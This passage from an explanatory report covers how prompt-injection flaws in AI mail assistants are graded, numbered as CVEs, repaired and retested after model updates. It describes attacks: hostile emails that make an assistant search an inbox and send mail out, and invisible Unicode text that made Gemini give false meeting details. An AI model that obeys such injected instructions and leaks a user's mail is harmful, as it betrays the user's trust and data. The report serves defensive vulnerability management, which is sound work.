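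It is hard to say whether the assistant counts as exposed if the agency lets staff open it only from its internal network. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes a duty to tag assets that outsiders can reach at a routable internet address, and the assistant might not meet that test. CERT/CC's wording covers access by untrusted people "regardless of its physical or logical location", which gives a better reason to count the assistant as exposed, because anyone can send it text by email.

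No known attacks use V3, so it isn't in the KEV catalogue. It seems automatable, though, since a program can collect addresses and send the same email to all of them. The attack takes effect when a user asks for a summary, which most will do sooner or later.

Technical impact depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. V3 exposes one user's mail, so its impact is partial if the system is the agency's whole mail service, but close to total if the system is that user's assistant and everything it can open. CISA changed its rating for EchoLeak from partial to total within three days.

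V3 therefore has a deadline of 14 days if its impact is partial and three days if it is total. An analyst who decided that the assistant wasn't exposed would allow 60 days in either case. With the tree, analysts don't have to argue about whether V3 scores 9.3 or 7.5, but disagreements about boundaries can still change the deadline by weeks.

An injection's success rate can also affect the result. CERT/CC counts an "importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control" as partial impact, which could cover an injection that rarely works, though CERT/CC gives no cutoff. A low rate might also lead an analyst to decide that attackers can't automate the attack "reliably". If both answers changed, the deadline for fixing an exposed assistant would be 60 days instead of three.

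V4 causes the same loss as V3 but needs a click. If the analyst decides that the click prevents reliable automation, and the impact is partial, the deadline for fixing V4 is 60 days, more than four times as long as V3's. Microsoft's AI bug bar puts the two findings only one grade apart.

### When a finding has no CVE

CISA publishes answers about exploitation, automation and impact for individual CVEs, so a federal agency has to answer only the exposure question itself. But CISA covers only 45.8% of CVEs, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells its own answers and claims 90% coverage. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* notes that the organisations that write CVE records don't commonly provide SSVC data either.

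A finding without a CVE can't be in the KEV catalogue, which identifies flaws by CVE number, even if attackers are exploiting it. Suppose attackers are using V3 against several agencies and nobody has assigned it a CVE. An agency that applied the table anyway would have to answer no to the exploitation question. If the impact were partial, the agency would have 14 days to fix the flaw instead of three. If the impact were total, the deadline would still be three days, but the agency would have no duty to check what the attackers had already taken.

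So a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it, especially for prompt injection, because victims may never trace the attack.

The current rules don't exclude AI products from getting CVEs. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. A numbering authority is an organisation that may assign CVEs, often the product's maker. The rules forbid it to base the decision to assign a CVE solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence.

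The authority should normally assign a CVE if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a product it covers and expects the flaw to become public. It should also disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires someone other than the maker to act or assess the risk. V3 could qualify on harm alone, even if the maker repairs it on its own servers. But the rules use "should" rather than "must", so the maker has some discretion.

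Three other rules affect how authorities number AI findings:

- **Filters:** Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability. A new wording that evades an injection filter therefore doesn't need its own CVE. A maker could misuse this rule to reject V3 as a mere filter bypass, so the report should describe the theft of mail and mention the filter only as an obstacle.
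- **Counting:** Flaws that a maker can fix independently should have separate CVEs. If the authority is unsure, it should assign only one. Thousands of wordings that all stop working when the maker removes one tool would share a number.
- **Shared weaknesses:** If no product can use some function safely, the rules require one CVE for the function. If a safe way exists, each vulnerable product needs its own. An assistant that reads strangers' mail without being able to send anything out is a safe way to prevent V3, which supports giving each vulnerable assistant its own CVE.

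More AI companies now make these decisions about their own products. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs to technical flaws in its products that outsiders report. Its policy covers flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, so its published CVEs don't include every flaw it has fixed. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority on 28 July 2026.

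### When the customer has nothing to patch

A CVE for a hosted assistant carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if every affected product runs only on the provider's servers. Customers who see the tag know they don't need to look for an update. They may still want to know what the assistant exposed before the fix, but the provider may be the only one with the logs.

Inside Privacy explains that the directive doesn't directly bind contractors unless their contracts require it, but agencies have to review those contracts. InfusionPoints adds that agencies remain accountable for the outside systems they use through FedRAMP. An agency may therefore be accountable for a fix it can't make.

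FedRAMP is closing part of this gap with provider rules that become mandatory on 7 December 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. Under the rules, providers are to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. For V3, that assumption would stop a provider from extending the deadline just because its testers had trouble repeating the attack.

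FedRAMP also lets a provider reduce a flaw's danger instead of fully repairing it, for example by making it unreachable from the internet. That suits prompt injection, which a provider may never be able to eliminate. On the first day, the maker of the mail assistant could stop the assistant from reading outside mail, then work on a better repair. The maker would have to block forwarded messages too, because a colleague might forward a hostile email without noticing.

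Forensic triage also needs to be adapted. CISA tells agencies to preserve computer memory and other short-lived data within 24 hours of a KEV listing and to report on the investigation within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the guidance. After V3, the useful evidence is the hostile email, the assistant's searches and the message it sent. An agency should agree with the provider in advance on how to get those records, since 72 hours leaves little time to negotiate access.

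### Which repairs lower the grade?

A repair can make an attack harder, less damaging or impossible. Only a change in what the attacker can achieve, or in what the victim has to do, clearly justifies a lower severity grade. The table shows five possible repairs to V3, with CVSS 3.1 scores calculated from V3's original 9.3.

| Repair | Microsoft's AI bug bar | CVSS 3.1 | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
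| Block the reported wording | Critical | 9.3 | Paraphrases, translations and hidden text |
| Close every route by which data can leave | No grade | 5.3, Medium | Every tool, link, image and draft |
| Let the assistant open only the day's messages | Critical | 7.2, High | Requests for older mail and other files |
| Require approval before sending | Important | 8.2, High | Misleading requests and saved permissions |
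| Retrain the model | Critical | 9.3 | The original email and rewritten versions, hundreds of times |

Blocking one wording of an attack is worth doing while attackers are using it, because it may stop them for a few hours. But a paraphrase can still cause the same theft, so the team should keep the finding open at its original grade.

The strongest of these repairs is to close the route by which data gets out, which leaves only V1, the altered answer. But V3 remains Critical if the maker removes the sending tool and the assistant can still share a file with an outside address.

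Narrowing the assistant's rights has a less certain effect. If an attacker can take only one day's mail, a scorer could reasonably reduce the confidentiality impact from High to Low, unless that day's mail is sensitive. The theft stays Critical under Microsoft's table, where the rating doesn't depend on how much is taken. Narrowing rights works better for V5, because an assistant with no right to change mailbox settings can't create the forwarding rule.

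An approval step justifies a lower grade only if the approval request accurately shows the message and its recipient. If testers can bypass the step with a misleading request or a saved permission, the score should go back to 9.3.

Retraining usually changes only how often the attack works, so the team should record the new success rate beside the grade and leave V3 at Critical. Even 300 failed attempts with the email wouldn't prove that the attack had stopped working. AIVSS would allow a lower score through its mitigation factor, but each successful theft is as harmful as before.

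A maker can often switch off a tool within hours, while retraining and testing a model may take weeks. If the deadline is three or 14 days, it makes sense to remove the sending tool first and restore it later with a proper approval step. Users temporarily lose a feature, but the maker doesn't have to falsely claim that a filter has solved the problem.

A record should keep both the original grade and the grade after repair, each with its date and the product version. If the team overwrites "Critical" with "Medium", a later reader can't tell whether the finding was never serious or a repair made it less so. Similarly, when a fix is incomplete, the CVE Program lets a numbering authority treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability with its own CVE or keep using the old number.

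### Why a model update can reopen a closed finding

The maker of a conventional program can expect a corrected line to stay fixed in later versions unless someone changes that code. A model's learned resistance to an attack isn't stored in one line, so its response to the old email can change when the maker trains or installs a new model, even if nobody has touched the mail tool. The new model may ignore injections that worked on the old one, or it may follow the instructions in an email that the old one resisted.

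A team may also need to reopen a finding when a model becomes more capable. An older model might have obeyed the hostile email but failed to find the right messages or use the sending tool correctly. If the team closed the finding because the attack never finished, a more capable model could complete the attack even if it is no easier to deceive.

The right time to retest depends on what prevents the attack:

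| What prevents the attack | Retest after a change to |
|---|---|
| The model's training | The model, its settings or the system prompt |
| A filter on incoming text | The filter, the model or the kinds of file the assistant reads |
| A closed exit for data | The tools, or the way the assistant displays links and images |
| Limited rights | The assistant's permissions or its connections to other services |
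| User approval | The approval screen or saved permissions |

A fix that blocks the route by which stolen data leaves can still work after the model is replaced, but a new tool can open another route. For example, if the developer lets the mail assistant send calendar invitations, a hostile email might make it invite the attacker to a meeting and put the stolen mail in the description.

Repairs outside the model also have the advantage of needing less retesting. A team that closed 40 findings by retraining would need 12,000 runs after each update to try each attack 300 times. It may need only a few direct calls to check a blocked tool.

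A developer who builds on someone else's hosted model may not notice when the provider changes it. If the provider offers fixed model versions, the developer can request one and rerun the saved attacks before moving to the next version. If the provider updates the model without a new version name, the developer has to rerun the attacks on a schedule.

When an old attack works again, the team should reopen the finding at its full grade and set a new deadline, because the earlier fix no longer protects users from losing their mail.

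### When the maker declines to repair

None of these deadlines applies if the maker decides there is no vulnerability. In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail reported to Google that its Gemini assistant obeyed text that users couldn't see. His technique, ASCII smuggling, uses Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but that a model can still read. Markopoulos hid such text in a calendar invitation and made Gemini give false details about the meeting, including its organiser. He also warned that a hidden instruction in an email could tell an assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information.

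Google replied that this wasn't a security bug because an attacker could exploit it only through social engineering (deceiving a person), and it took no action. FireTail objected that users can't be careful about text they can't see. It had also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot weren't susceptible to the same hidden characters, which suggests a fix was practical. FireTail published the attack after Google's refusal. FireTail sells monitoring for AI systems, so it had a commercial interest in the publicity, but anyone could check its technical claim.

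Google's ruling is consistent with giving no grade to V1, where an attacker only alters an answer. It is less convincing for a false organiser, because people decide whether to trust an invitation partly by who sent it. Under Microsoft's spoofing rules, a false organiser could be rated Moderate or Important. Theft of mail would be a different finding. The bounty rules Google announced on 6 October 2025 reward leaks of sensitive information, so a researcher who demonstrated the inbox search from start to finish would have had a stronger case than one who only warned about it.

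A researcher who disagrees with a maker can also ask the CVE Program to intervene. If the maker is a numbering authority, it has the first chance to assign a CVE. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must have another authority assign the CVE within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

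If the maker denies that an unpublished flaw is a vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure, which has no 72-hour limit. A researcher who wants a quick decision therefore has a reason to publish first, which tells attackers about the flaw before users have a fix. Even if the researcher wins the dispute, the CVE Program can't order the maker to fix anything. But a CVE would let CISA add the flaw to its list once attacks began, and would give customers a number to cite when they ask the maker why the flaw hasn't been fixed.
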